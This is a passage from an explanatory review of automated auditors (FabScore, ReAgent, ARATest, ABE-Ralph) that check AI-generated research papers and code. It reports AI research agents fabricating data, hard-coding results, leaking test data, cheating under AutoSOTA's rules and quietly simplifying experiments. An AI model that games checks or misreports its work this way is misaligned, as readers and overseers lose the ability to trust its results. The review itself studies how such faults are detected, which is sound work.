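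The same reviews show that a high verified share is little evidence of quality. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and the average soundness score was 2.15 out of 4. FARS checks its numbers against the saved results while it writes a paper, which probably helps explain why FabScore verified 97.9% of them, but that check can't fix a narrow or badly designed experiment.

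### What the AI reviewers raised

Agents4Science also had AI reviewers, and Chen and colleagues compared their reviews with FabScore's flags. The reviewers criticised 142 (13.8%) of the 1,027 claims flagged in the 38 conference papers with fabrications. They criticised 51.9% of the data fabrications, 32.5% of the result fabrications and 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. Of the 49 reviews that raised at least one flagged claim, 63.3% did so by pointing out a contradiction within the paper, and only 4.1% by comparing the paper with its code.

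The 13.8% probably understates what the reviewers noticed. Another language model decided whether a review covered a claim, and its instructions required the review to mention that specific claim and criticise it. A reviewer who wrote that the whole evaluation looked simulated might get no credit for the 40 numbers that evaluation produced. The figure is also a share of FabScore's own flags, so it measures overlap rather than the reviewers' recall and excludes problems that they found and FabScore missed.

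The comparison shows that reviews based mainly on a paper's text miss most mismatches between the paper and its code. It doesn't show whether running the code helps, since an auditor could have found most of the same flaws by reading the repository.

### What execution contributed

Chen and colleagues had a language model sort the flags by reason, using FabScore's explanation of each one. The counts below are calculated from their reported percentages and leave out a few flags with other reasons.

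| Verdict | Reason | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Data fabrication (99) | Artificial data in place of real data | 64 |
| | Wrong or non-existent dataset name | 21 |
| | Values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14 |
| Experiment fabrication (1,174) | Simulated or hard-coded values replace part of the experiment | 524 |
| | Wrong formula or metric | 282 |
| | Steps differ from the description | 221 |
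| | Model or dataset unavailable | 45 |
| | Software bug | 41 |
| Result fabrication (206) | Conflict with saved logs or files | 177 |
| | Conflict with a rerun | 21 |
| | Mathematically impossible value | 6 |

Only 10.2% of the 206 result fabrications, about 21 flags, were based on a conflict with a rerun. That is 1.4% of all 1,479 flags. Another 85.9% of the result fabrications conflicted with logs or other files the research system had saved, which an auditor can find by reading. In one FARS paper, for example, a table reports an improvement of about 10 percentage points, while the results file records 2.2.

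Execution may have contributed to some of the other flags. An agent could find a bug when a script crashes, or a missing model when the download fails. If it found every bug and every wrong or unavailable model or dataset this way, the total would rise to about 128 flags, or 9%. That assumption is generous, because reading can also reveal many of these problems. But 9% is not a strict maximum, since a run could also have drawn the agent's attention to a wrong formula.

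The two largest groups of flags, typed-in results and wrong formulas, make up more than half of the total. Running a script that contains a typed-in success rate returns that rate, and a wrong formula gives the same wrong value every time. An auditor that only compared fresh output with the paper would therefore often have marked such claims as reproduced.

The 1.4% measures what reruns add after a careful reading. If FabScore had run the code first, it would have credited reruns with some of the 177 conflicts with saved files. The rule for claims with several faults also keeps some rerun findings out of the count, because a claim with a wrong formula and a wrong result counts only as an experiment fabrication. The 1.4% is still the relevant figure for someone who already has a static auditor and is considering adding execution.

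Neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many claims the agent ran code for. If it ran code for 50 claims, 21 conflicts would be a high yield, but if it ran code for 2,000, they would be about 1%. The audit files should contain the number, because FabScore's static analysis records how many claims it passes on for execution, and the agent saves raw output only when it has run a command. Chen and colleagues' code page also lists an option that stops the system after static analysis. With it, they could have audited the same papers with and without execution and compared the verdicts, as Bai and colleagues did with MechEvalAgent, but they report no such ablation.

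Running code can also confirm sound claims, which a count of flags leaves out. FabScore verified about 3,490 claims, and some of those verdicts must have depended on execution, for instance where a figure had a plotting script but no saved data. An auditor that only read the files would have had to leave such claims open or trust the logs, which may contain the same false number as the paper, as in Dong's planted fabrications. Some of FabScore's "verified" verdicts may have this weakness too, because a saved file that matches the paper can be enough for a claim to pass. FabScore could not run everything, though, because some experiments take too long to rerun during an audit.

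### The human check

To test FabScore's accuracy, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 of the papers and audited them with two agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.4. Six people with AI research experience then examined the flags, with two judging each flag independently and then discussing it until they agreed.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 144 | 337 |
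| Confirmed as fabrications | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed flags with the right type | 83.8% | 92.2% |

The problems Claude Code flagged were almost always real, but it sometimes misidentified them. In 18 of its 25 errors, it reported a result fabrication where the people found an experiment fabrication. Chen and colleagues think it found a conflict between a log and the paper and did not look further into the code. Codex's errors were mostly false alarms. In 54 of its 67 unconfirmed flags, it reported an experiment fabrication where the people considered the evidence insufficient.

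The team chose Claude Code for the full study because of its precision. The 98.6% figure may be slightly too high, because the evaluators saw FabScore's verdict and explanation next to each claim, and a persuasive explanation can influence a judgement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hid their checker's verdicts from the annotators for this reason. Flags from the same paper also often share a cause, so the 144 flags provide less evidence than 144 independent ones would.

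### How much did Claude Code miss?

The human check covered only flags, so it doesn't measure recall, but the results for the two agents still give a rough upper limit on it.

Codex found 270 confirmed fabricated claims in the 30 papers, and Claude Code found 142. If both agents worked from the same list of claims, Claude Code's recall was at most 142/270, or 53%, and it was lower if Codex missed any fabrications. If the two sets of confirmed fabrications had no overlap, the total would be at least 412 and Claude Code's recall at most 34%.

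The same assumption implies that Claude Code marked at least 128 fabricated claims as verified or unverifiable. If its recall was no better across all 144 papers, at least 40% of the claims would be fabricated rather than 21.2%. This extrapolates far from a small, clustered sample, but it suggests treating 21.2% as a minimum.

That assumption may be wrong. In the published code, the user's chosen agent also extracts the claims, and the paper doesn't explain whether Claude Code and Codex shared a list. Suppose a table reports a score for each of ten datasets, and Codex records ten claims where Claude Code records one. A single fault would then give Codex ten confirmed flags and Claude Code one, although both found it. Scoring both agents against one fixed list of claims would settle the question.

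If the lists were the same, choosing Claude Code meant missing many real faults. Codex raised 193 more flags, of which the evaluators confirmed 128, and the other 65 were false alarms. High precision is safer for a published fabrication rate or an accusation against an author. An editor who plans to examine every flag anyway might prefer Codex because it finds more real faults, despite the extra false alarms.

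## ReAgent: static and executed checks on 96 repositories

FabScore decides claim by claim whether it needs to run any code, so it doesn't separate results from reading the code from results from running it. ReAgent first audits the repository without executing it, then runs the experiments, and records a separate verdict for each step. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ReAgent on 96 repositories produced by an AI research system. They had also audited these repositories by hand, which makes it possible to count the flaws that a rerun would have missed.

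### From a claim to a test

ReAgent first turns each claim in the paper into a *claim contract*, a record of the claim's type, the components and datasets involved, the metric, the settings, the reported result, and its place in the text. For the main result of the blood-sample paper, the contract would list the classifier, the 1,000 patients, the 50 features, the split into 800 and 200, and the reported accuracy of 88.0%.

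ReAgent then looks for the matching code. It first reads the README, configuration files and scripts that start the experiments to learn how the project runs, then opens the code behind particular claims. It links each contract to the modules, data, settings and metric calculation it finds.

A *review agent* examines these links and flags missing implementations, settings that differ from the paper and broken dependencies. The claim about a second hospital would fail here because no code loads that hospital's data. If checking a claim requires running code, ReAgent writes an *executable target* that specifies how to test the claim, the resources needed, the expected output and the evidence to keep.

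### Planning, running and repairing

In the execution stage, the review agent picks a target and writes a plan that includes the expected observations and a stopping rule. A *reproduce agent* installs the software, fetches the available data and launches the experiment. ReAgent stores the commands, settings, logs and output with the claim they concern. After each round, the review agent either accepts the evidence or revises the plan. The process ends when every target has an answer, the budget runs out or the agents stop making progress.

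This loop could favour the audited paper. The plan contains the expected result, whereas MechEvalAgent hides the report from the agent that repeats the experiment. If an auditor stops at the first match but tries again after a mismatch, noisy results get several chances to match. Shen and colleagues don't measure whether this happened.

The reproduce agent may make small compatibility fixes, such as correcting a file path or the software configuration, but it may not change the experimental method or the algorithm. In the blood-sample example, it could correct an old file name that makes the evaluation script crash, but it could not move feature selection to after the split, even though that would be better science.

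The line between the two kinds of change isn't always clear. Version 0.22 of the Python library scikit-learn raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. An auditor that installs a newer version because the old one no longer works may therefore change the model without editing the research code. Reducing the batch size so that a model fits into memory is also an unclear case. Shen and colleagues describe no automatic check that the agent obeys the rule, but ReAgent keeps the command history, so a person could check.

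For each claim it tries to test, ReAgent gives one of four verdicts:

- *Matched*: the run supports the reported result.
- *Mismatched*: the run produces a result that contradicts the reported one.
- *Blocked*: something the run needs is missing or unusable.
- *Not reproduced*: the attempt does not recover the result. Shen and colleagues don't define this verdict precisely, but it presumably covers attempts that end without a clear cause.

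### Where the repositories came from

All of the repositories come from AutoSOTA, a system that Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) built to improve published machine-learning methods. It takes a paper with public code, reruns the method to get a baseline, then edits the code repeatedly and keeps the version with the best score. It therefore starts from code that usually works, unlike systems that write a project from scratch. Some mismatches may have come from the original human authors.

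Under AutoSOTA's rules against cheating, agents may not change the evaluation script, hard-code predictions, use test data in training or replace an average over several runs with the best run. Li and colleagues added these rules because agents cheated more often in early experiments than they had expected. Even so, they classed 20 of 125 attempts as invalid because the supervising agent had not prevented possible violations.

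AutoSOTA's public release contained 188 repositories, and Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of them:

| Reason for exclusion | Repositories |
|---|---|
| No report | 3 |
| No source code | 10 |
| Dataset or checkpoint unavailable | 79 |

A *checkpoint* is a file of trained model weights. Li and colleagues had screened out papers whose software wouldn't install, so most of the 79 experiments had presumably run on the original team's machines. The missing files were therefore probably left out of the release or have since disappeared. *Blocked* was thus the right verdict for almost half of the collection even before the audit began. The results below describe the other half.

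To establish the ground truth for the static check, three Claude models searched each repository for possible issues, and three of the researchers compared every candidate with the code. They also inspected the repositories where the models found nothing. For the executed check, agents reran the experiments while people examined the records and repeated some failed runs by hand. A flaw that both the Claude models and the researchers overlooked would be labeled sound code, and an auditor that correctly reported it would be marked as raising a false alarm, as happened with some of Dong's "clean" packages.

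The researchers found at least one static issue in 28 of the 96 repositories.

| Issue | Count |
|---|---|
| The code's central steps differ from the described method | 10 |
| Test data or labels leak into training or tuning | 7 |
| Settings differ from the reported ones | 4 |
| A described method is missing | 4 |
| A module exists but does nothing | 1 |
| Results are hard-coded | 1 |
| Fabricated dataset | 0 |
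| Other, such as missing dependencies or undocumented settings | 6 |

The first seven rows add up to 27, one fewer than the number of affected repositories, so at least one repository counts as inconsistent only because of an issue in the last row. Fabricated data and typed-in results are much rarer here than in FabScore's papers, likely partly because AutoSOTA begins with a real dataset and a working experiment. Excluding repositories without data probably also removed some candidates.

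### Rebuilding the static counts

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with two other auditors, all using GPT-5.4. One was a static baseline adapted from Luo and colleagues' method. The other was the coding agent Codex, which could run code and received the same paper, repository, instructions and computing environment as ReAgent. An auditor's verdict on a repository was "inconsistent" if the auditor reported at least one issue.

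The counts can be calculated from the published percentages. ReAgent's recall was 82.14%, or 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories. Its accuracy was 78.13%, or 75 correct verdicts out of 96, so it must have passed 75 − 23 = 52 of the 68 consistent repositories and flagged the other 16. The same arithmetic gives the counts in the other rows.

| Auditor | Inconsistent and flagged | Inconsistent and missed | Consistent but flagged | Consistent and passed | Correct |
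|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 28 | 0 | 66 | 2 | 30 |
| Codex | 19 | 9 | 47 | 21 | 40 |
| ReAgent | 23 | 5 | 16 | 52 | 75 |
| Always "consistent" | 0 | 28 | 0 | 68 | 68 |

The static baseline has perfect recall because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. The scoring rule contributes to the high number of flags. If errors were independent and false positives occurred at the rates Luo and colleagues measured with logs and code, a sound project that went through all four of their checks would get at least one false flag about 77% of the time (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73). The baseline also looks for flaws that the researchers did not label, such as biased benchmark selection. Its score here is therefore a poor guide to what reading can achieve.

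Although Codex could run the code, it flagged 68% of the inconsistent repositories and 69% of the consistent ones, so its flags were no help in telling the two apart.

ReAgent is clearly better than both, but it gave only seven more correct verdicts than an auditor that always answers "consistent" would. As with MechEvalAgent's agreement figures, accuracy is a poor measure here because most items are sound. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories, with a false positive rate of 24% and a precision of 59%. An editor who checked only its 39 flags would examine 57 fewer repositories and miss five flawed ones. The test had only 28 flawed repositories, so the 95% confidence interval for ReAgent's recall is wide, from about 64% to 92%.

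As in Dong's study, the score may also credit flags raised for the wrong reason, such as an objection to a harmless setting in a repository that leaks test data.

### Rebuilding the counts for the executed check

The executed check tested whether a run supported the reported result. Shen and colleagues counted *matched* as yes and the other three verdicts as no. They found that 33 of the 96 repositories reproduced their reported numbers, so an auditor that always answers "no" would be correct on the other 63.

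| Auditor | Completed an experiment | Right on the executed check | Right on both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 58 | 76 | 34 |
| ReAgent | 73 | 87 | 68 |
| Always "consistent" and "no" | 0 | 63 | 43 |

(This treats the 33 as the human count. If it came from ReAgent's own verdicts, nine of which were wrong, always answering "no" would be right for between 54 and 72 repositories.)

ReAgent's lead over a constant answer is much larger here than in the static check. On both checks together, Codex did worse than the constant answers. The published figures don't show how many of ReAgent's nine errors were false matches and how many were missed ones. The split matters because a false match could lead an auditor to accept a number that the code doesn't produce. Shen and colleagues also don't say which agents made the runs behind the ground truth. If ReAgent's own runs were among them, its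 reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

No comparison between these auditors isolates the effect of running code. Codex and ReAgent can both run code, so the gap between them reflects ReAgent's contracts, planning and record-keeping. The static baseline can't run code, but it also uses a different method to look for different flaws. Isolating the effect would require comparing ReAgent with and without its execution stage. ReAgent's static verdicts come close to the version without it, since the static stage runs nothing, but the final assessment considers static and executed evidence together, and the paper doesn't report whether a run ever changed a static verdict.

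### Eight repositories with the right numbers and the wrong description

The most useful result combines the two human checks. Eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers still contradicted their papers. The other cells in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reproduced the reported number | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the paper | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Static issue | 8 | 20 | 28 |
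| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

An auditor that only reran the code would have approved all eight. ReAgent's static stage caught seven of them, and the eighth passed both the static and executed checks.

A rerun can't catch this kind of flaw, for the same reason it can't catch a typed-in number or a wrong formula. Suppose a paper describes method A, but its repository contains method B and the paper reports B's score. The auditor runs B and gets the reported score without ever testing A. To find the mismatch, the auditor has to compare the description with the code, or write new code from the description, as MechEvalAgent's replicating agent sometimes did.

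A successful rerun provided hardly any evidence that a repository was consistent. Of the 33 repositories that reproduced, 76% were consistent, compared with 71% of all 96. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance.

A failed rerun was no better as a warning. If an auditor treated every verdict except *matched* as a flaw, it would flag 20 of the 28 inconsistent repositories but also 43 of the 68 consistent ones. Some of those 43 probably do have a real fault, a reported result that the code can't produce. Reading would often miss such a fault, so execution could add the most in this group. Shen and colleagues don't report how many of the 43 were mismatched and how many were blocked, so the number of flawed repositories that only execution exposed could be anywhere from zero to 43.

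They attribute most failed verifications to broken evaluation pipelines, missing files and incomplete repositories, which suggests a figure well below 43. But ReAgent completed an experiment in 73 repositories and reproduced the reported numbers in only 33, so at least 40 ran without reproducing them. A completed run can still end as *blocked* if only part of the pipeline works, as in the checkpoint case below.

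### A gain credited to the wrong method

The claimed result in one repository is a 15.86% reduction in PEHE, from 0.1829 to 0.1539, on IHDP, a standard dataset for estimating the effect of a treatment on each person. PEHE measures how far the estimated effects are from the true ones. Li and colleagues list the same percentage gain for the pretrained effect estimator that Balazadeh presents in *CausalPFN*.

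The report attributes the gain to "propensity-feature augmentation" combined with robust ensembling. The augmentation would add a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment, to the model's inputs. ReAgent's static stage found that the evaluation code instead used an *S-learner*, a single model μ that takes a person's characteristics *x* and the treatment as inputs. The estimated effect is μ(*x*, 1) − μ(*x*, 0), the difference between the model's predictions with and without the treatment.

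If the code runs as delivered, it should return about 0.1539 every time. The number could be correct, but a researcher who read the report and added a propensity score to another model would be copying something the experiment never tested.

### A gain of 0.11 points

Another repository reports that twelve rounds of optimisation raised an AUROC (another name for the AUC used earlier) from 99.31 to 99.42. The starting value matches the one Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report for earthquakes around Anchorage, Alaska, in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences*. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) used the same earthquake data. It treats sequences from San Mateo, California, as normal, and the detector has to recognise those from Anchorage as different.

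ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. Codex ran a simplified version because of limited computing resources and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement. Simplifying an evaluation is sometimes unavoidable, but the result then applies only to the simplified version. Codex could have reported that it had not run the full evaluation and left the claim open.

ReAgent's match confirms the reported score, but not that it is an improvement. With a 5% tolerance, the old score, the new score and many worse ones would all match, so an auditor who wants to test the gain has to run both versions and measure the noise. AutoSOTA also keeps the best version it finds, so some of the gain could be luck. If twelve useless changes each moved the score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, the best of them would beat the baseline by about 0.11 points on average (1.63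 × 0.07). Whether the real noise is that large is unknown. ReAgent is instructed to reproduce the reported experiment, so it could still judge a lucky gain *matched*.

### The checkpoint that was a web page

The last repository reports a PSNR of 32.24 dB from a pipeline that uses seven seeds. PSNR measures how closely a processed image resembles the original, and higher is better. The static stage found that the code matched the documented workflow. When ReAgent tried to run the pipeline, only the evaluation stage worked, and it gave a PSNR of 30.66 dB.

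ReAgent traced the problem to the file `weights/PFCNet.pth`, which should have contained trained model weights but was an HTML page. This can happen when a download link leads to a login or error page and a script saves that page under the expected name. An auditor that checked only whether the file existed would have missed this. Without the weights, ReAgent could not generate new output, so it gave the verdict *blocked*.

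The score of 30.66 probably belongs to the original method. *Elevating Flow-Guided Video Inpainting with Reference Generation* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2024) reports the same PSNR for its system, which removes objects from video and fills in the background. The system's last step is a "per-frame completion network", which would fit the file name. If this is the right paper, ReAgent may have scored the method before AutoSOTA's changes, in which case the result is no evidence for or against 32.24.

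An auditor that compared the two numbers mechanically could have wrongly accused the paper of exaggeration, because the difference of 1.58 decibels corresponds to about 44% more squared error. The difference is only 4.9% of the reported value, so an auditor with a flat 5% tolerance would instead have made the mistake of declaring a match without ever running the improved method.

This one case is the main evidence that ReAgent can tell *blocked* from *mismatched*. The accuracy score doesn't test the distinction, because it counts both verdicts as "no". The distinction matters to people who receive the audit because they would ask the authors for a working file if a claim is blocked, but for an explanation of the result if it is mismatched.

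## ARATest and ABE-Ralph: testing a claim instead of repeating a run

A rerun repeats any mistake that produced the original number, which is how eight repositories in ReAgent's test reproduced their results even though the code contradicted the paper. *REPRO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that assess social science, cites such a mistake in a 2018 paper by Christensen and Timmins, whose code set the colour variable to zero both for people recorded as white and for people recorded as "other". Correcting it changed the main findings significantly.

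ARATest (2026) turns a claim into a *property*, a precise condition the results must satisfy, and tests it on reported or new results. ABE-Ralph (2026) compares an experiment with the published method it is supposed to reproduce.

### A research record that a program can search

ARATest works on an *agent-native research artifact*, or ARA, a folder format that Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. They argue that ordinary papers leave out much of what an agent needs to repeat the work. Of 8,921 reproduction requirements for 23 machine-learning papers, the papers fully specified only 45.4%. An ARA has four main folders:

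- `logic` holds the claims, what would disprove each one, and the planned experiments.
- `src` holds the code, settings and software environment.
- `trace` holds the history of the project, including failed attempts.
- `evidence` holds the raw result tables and logs.

Each claim points to its experiments and evidence. An auditor can also withhold the `evidence` folder from a verifying agent, as MechEvalAgent does with the report. A language-model tool called the compiler converts existing papers and repositories into ARAs, so researchers don't have to write them by hand.

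The claims are written in prose, and the code doesn't determine what they mean. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) points out that analysis code alone is often not enough to understand an analyst's reasoning, let alone judge it.

### From a sentence to a property

In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) borrow a method from software engineering called property-based testing. A programmer states a condition that must hold for every input, and a generator produces many inputs to test it. For example, reversing a list twice must return the original list. A list that fails is a counterexample the programmer can inspect. Even if every generated list passes, the condition could still fail on an untested one.

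To test a research claim, an agent writes a *declaration*. It picks from a set of recurring forms, such as "A is higher than B on every named dataset" or "the ratio of A to B has this value", and fills in the quantities, the cases the claim covers and the rounding rule. Ordinary code computes the verdict, so the same declaration and evidence always give the same verdict.

A test has to use the right cases as well as make the right comparison. *LCA-on-the-Line*, by Shi and colleagues, claims that on four named datasets, a measure called LCA distance predicts a classifier's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than the classifier's ordinary accuracy does. The reported correlations support this on all four. On ObjectNet, for instance, the correlation is 0.956 for LCA distance and 0.522 for ordinary accuracy. The order reverses on a fifth dataset, ImageNet-v2 (0.582 against 0.980), which the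 claim explicitly excludes. A test that included ImageNet-v2 would wrongly reject the claim. ARATest reports that the claim holds and notes ImageNet-v2 as a documented limit of the claim. If the claim had covered shifted datasets in general, the ImageNet-v2 result would have counted against it.

For each case the comparison can hold, fail or remain undecided. A claim about every case is violated if one case fails, holds if all cases hold, and is otherwise inconclusive. The undecided cases come from rounding. Suppose the last printed digits of two values have units *u*₁ and *u*₂ (0.01 for a number such as 84.75). ARATest treats the comparison as undecided if the values are equal or differ by less than

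ε = max(*u*₁, *u*₂) / 2.

The values 84.75 and 84.77 differ by 0.02, which is more than 0.005, so the second counts as higher. This rule accounts only for rounding, so in the blood-sample paper it would count the new training objective's change from 85.0% to 88.0% as an improvement, even though the gain disappears with other seeds.

### One claim from sentence to verdict

A paper by Zhao, Hajishirzi and Cao presents APT, a way of shrinking language models while training them. The paper states that APT trains 8.4 times faster than a competing method on the model RoBERTa, and 8.2 times faster on T5. He and colleagues tested the claim as follows:

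1. The declaration requires the ratio of two training times in the paper's table to round to the stated speedup, at one decimal place, for each model.
2. ARATest reads the two times for RoBERTa, 5,128.3 and 592.1. Allowing for rounding in both, the ratio lies between 8.660 and 8.662.
3. A stated speedup of 8.4 allows anything from 8.35 to 8.45. The ranges don't overlap, so the verdict is *violated*. The T5 speedup fails too.
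4. ARATest saves the declaration, the values and their source lines. The researchers moved the artifact to another folder and recomputed the same verdict from this record alone.
5. An AI reviewer checked the values against the original paper, in case the compiler had copied them wrongly. The stated speedups match a more coarsely rounded table in the paper's first version.

APT's authors confirmed the error. The error barely affects their argument, because the RoBERTa speedup is larger than they claimed. For T5, one of the paper's tables gives 9.33, while the raw times in another give 8.13. An auditor with a 5% tolerance would have missed the RoBERTa error, because 8.66 is only 3.1% above 8.4.

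No research code ran at any point. In this mode ARATest is a static auditor that does exact arithmetic on reported results.

### 243 claims from 33 artifacts

He and colleagues then tested how many claims ARATest can handle, using all 243 claims in 33 existing artifacts, most of them made from machine-learning papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, wrote a declaration for each claim or recorded why it could not. A separate AI session checked whether each declaration preserved the whole claim.

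| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Holds | 32 |
| Violated | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 14 |
| No faithful declaration with all its evidence | 189 |

ARATest decided 40 of the 243 claims, about one in six. Five of those decisions only compare a claim with a reported summary. Of the 189 claims it could not test, 49 are too unclear to declare and 123 need a different kind of check. For example, theorems and explanations of how a method works don't fit the available forms. Coverage on new papers may be lower, because the researchers designed the forms while looking at these claims.

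The review step caught claims that the agent had altered. In a version with only the basic forms, the agent declared 24 claims and the reviewer accepted 18. Five of the other six had changed the original claim, for example by replacing a rounded ratio with an inequality. An easier claim is more likely to pass, and the pass would look like support for the original.

Two of the eight violations were numerical errors in papers. One was the APT speedups, and the other was in a paper by Knappe and colleagues on combining several answers from a language model. That paper states that one method gains 3.14 and 0.97 points on two sets of maths problems, but averaging the results in its table gives 2.44 and 0.91. The stated gains match the paper's other method, although one matches only after a printed value is recalculated. Knappe and colleagues confirmed this error as well.

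Two more violations were smaller mismatches in a table caption and in a project's released data. The remaining four, half of the total, came from the artifacts and pointed to faults in the conversion. In one, the compiler had swapped two column headings, and in two others it had turned a cautious claim into a strict one. Somebody therefore has to check the original paper before blaming its authors.

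Rounding made seven of the 14 inconclusive claims undecidable. One paper reports a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by 0.05, so a gain calculated from them could be off by 0.1, too much to confirm a figure stated to within 0.05. Unrounded results or a new run could settle such claims.

### 553 planted errors

In their second experiment, He and colleagues planted 553 errors in the result tables of two papers. They swapped values between methods or shifted a value by as little as one unit in its last digit. They kept an error only if it made a true comparison false. ARATest and two language-model judges running on GPT-6 Luna received the same data and written property. One judge could also use a calculator.

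| | ARATest | Judge | Judge with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 553 | 342 | 319 |
| Correct verdicts on 504 distinct inputs | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| False alarms on 19 sound inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average seconds per check | 1.7 | 15.1 | 16.8 |

The perfect score was close to guaranteed, since the property was correct and the planted errors counted as errors because they violated it. The result shows that the arithmetic works, but not how often an agent would write the right property for a new claim. With only 19 sound inputs, zero false alarms is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 15%.

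The first row understates how often the judges noticed that something was wrong, because a judge got credit only if it identified the planted error. In 127 of its 211 misses, the plain judge correctly rejected the property because of a different comparison, so it rejected the property for 469 of the 553 errors. But 485 of the 504 inputs violated their property, so an auditor that always answered "violated" would have been right on 96% of them, more often than either judge. The judges' answers also varied over five attempts, with the plain judge giving the same verdict every time on 396 inputs and the judge with the calculator on 259. The calculator helped little because the judge called it on only 44 inputs and then hit an input limit on 37 of those.

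A looser tolerance would have hidden many errors. The researchers repeated the check with different values of ε on 24 altered tables. At 0.005, ARATest caught all 24. At 0.01, it missed 12, and at 0.02 and above it caught only the six in which two methods had swapped values.

All of these checks read numbers from a table. In a small side test, He and colleagues also ran a short helper program, taken from a coding benchmark, with three planted bugs, such as `x > 0` changed to `x >= 0`. ARATest and both judges caught all three from the saved output.

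### New runs on unmodified code

A table can only support a claim on the cases its authors measured. ARATest can therefore send an agent to get new ones, which makes it an executing auditor. Each kind of change is an *experiment family*, and there are four by default:

- Seed resampling repeats the experiment with new random seeds.
- Order permutation rearranges the rows of the data.
- Null calibration runs the method on data that contain no real effect, to see how often it reports one.
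- Configuration substitution replaces one setting, for instance with the value the paper states.

The agent first reruns the code at its original settings. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the reported value, the agent stops, and ARATest gives no verdict on the claim. Otherwise, ARATest freezes the plan. The agent then changes only what the family allows, and it can't change the property. It runs the experiments in an isolated environment and saves the results with a list of its code changes.

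*When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes agents that follow the same order with published empirical studies. They must reproduce the main coefficients to within 15% before they vary the analysis choices. Reviews of their code found five blocking problems and 41 major ones across ten assessments. The team settled all of them before reading the results, which makes it harder to keep fixing code until the answer looks right.

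He and colleagues prepared six papers for this experiment, but only two qualified. The other four did not reproduce the reported value, needed unavailable hardware, ran too long or had no licence permitting use. One qualifying paper covers MMD-FUSE, a statistical test of whether two samples come from different distributions. Its rejection rate is how often it reports a difference. The other covers Simformer, which estimates the hidden parameters of a simulation. Its score, C2ST, measures how easily a classifier can tell Simformer's output from the correct output, and a score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart.

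| Code | Change | Result | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | New seeds | Average rejection rate 0.2075 | 0.13 to 0.23 | Holds |
| MMD-FUSE | New row order | Average rejection rate 0.185 | 0.13 to 0.23 | Holds |
| MMD-FUSE | No real difference in the data | Average rejection rate 0.0525 | 0.020 to 0.085 | Holds |
| MMD-FUSE | Paper's temperature setting | Rate falls by 0.0415 | Interval within ±0.05 | Inconclusive |
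| Simformer | New seeds | C2ST 0.603 and 0.592 | Average 0.581 to 0.641 | Holds |
| Simformer | New data order | C2ST rises by 0.013 and 0.018 | No limit set | Inconclusive |

One MMD-FUSE seed gave a rate of 0.235, above the upper limit. The claim was about the average over seeds, so ARATest did not count this as a violation.

The temperature test best shows what running the code added. The MMD-FUSE paper states one temperature, but the released code uses another. Simply rerunning the released code would never reveal the mismatch. A reader could find it, but could not know that it lowers a rejection rate of around 0.2 by about a fifth. The 95% interval for the drop, 0.030 to 0.053, excludes zero, so the setting matters. But the interval also includes the limit of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive under the rule set in advance.

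Several tests also include *control runs* whose outcome is known in advance. Shuffling the labels in MMD-FUSE must lower the rejection rate, and it did, to 0.075. Without a control, an agent that forgot to change anything would report a stable result. In the blood-sample paper, the typed-in 93.0% accuracy would pass a stability test because it would stay the same with every new seed, but it would fail a control with shuffled labels because it wouldn't drop.

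The method worked much less well without researchers supervising each run. He and colleagues ran a continuous service on three artifacts, and only seven of its 60 scheduled runs returned complete reports. Those reports produced 11 checks, of which six held and five were inconclusive. In three of the four MMD-FUSE batches that held, the agent reused a seed or row order already in the artifact, so those runs were reruns rather than probes. In another artifact, an optimiser crashed in all four attempts on a seed that the declaration required. The researchers rightly kept the seed and reported no verdict, though dropping it would have been easier.

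The agent may also run the wrong experiment, so ARATest treats a failed case from a new run as feedback, not as a refutation. People have reviewed very little of this work. AI sessions checked the declarations and the experiment designs, and the only people who confirmed any finding were those who wrote the two papers with numerical errors. The researchers also chose some of the limits themselves, including the range of 0.13 to 0.23. A declaration can leave out the hard cases, and He and colleagues state that a pass does not certify a claim.

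### ABE-Ralph: a reproduction held to its reference

ARATest can't detect whether an experiment used the method named in the claim. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with ABE-Ralph, which audits AI agents that try to reproduce well-known machine-learning papers. An agent short of time or memory may simplify the experiment, get a plausible number and not mention the change.

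Before any code runs, a language model writes the paper's requirements into a *contract*. One contract covers DPR, a method for finding passages that answer a question. It names two datasets, requires DPR to beat the keyword-search method BM25, and gives an acceptable range for each score, such as 0.73 to 0.80 for the share of questions with a relevant passage among the top 20. It also sets a limit of 18 hours on a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

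The agent then finds the data and code, does a trial run on five to ten samples, runs the experiment and writes a report. If the experiment runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink the images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels, because that changes the experiment. After the report, the agent compares the code with the contract, fixes any discrepancies and runs the experiment again, for up to three rounds.

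ABE-Ralph looks for five patterns. Yu and colleagues report how many of 30 reproductions showed each one:

| Pattern | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Core method or comparison missing or replaced | 5 | The agent never ran the slower image generator that DDIM is supposed to beat |
| Undisclosed change to the experiment | 6 | The agent trained the summariser PEGASUS from scratch on 50,000 examples instead of starting from the pretrained model |
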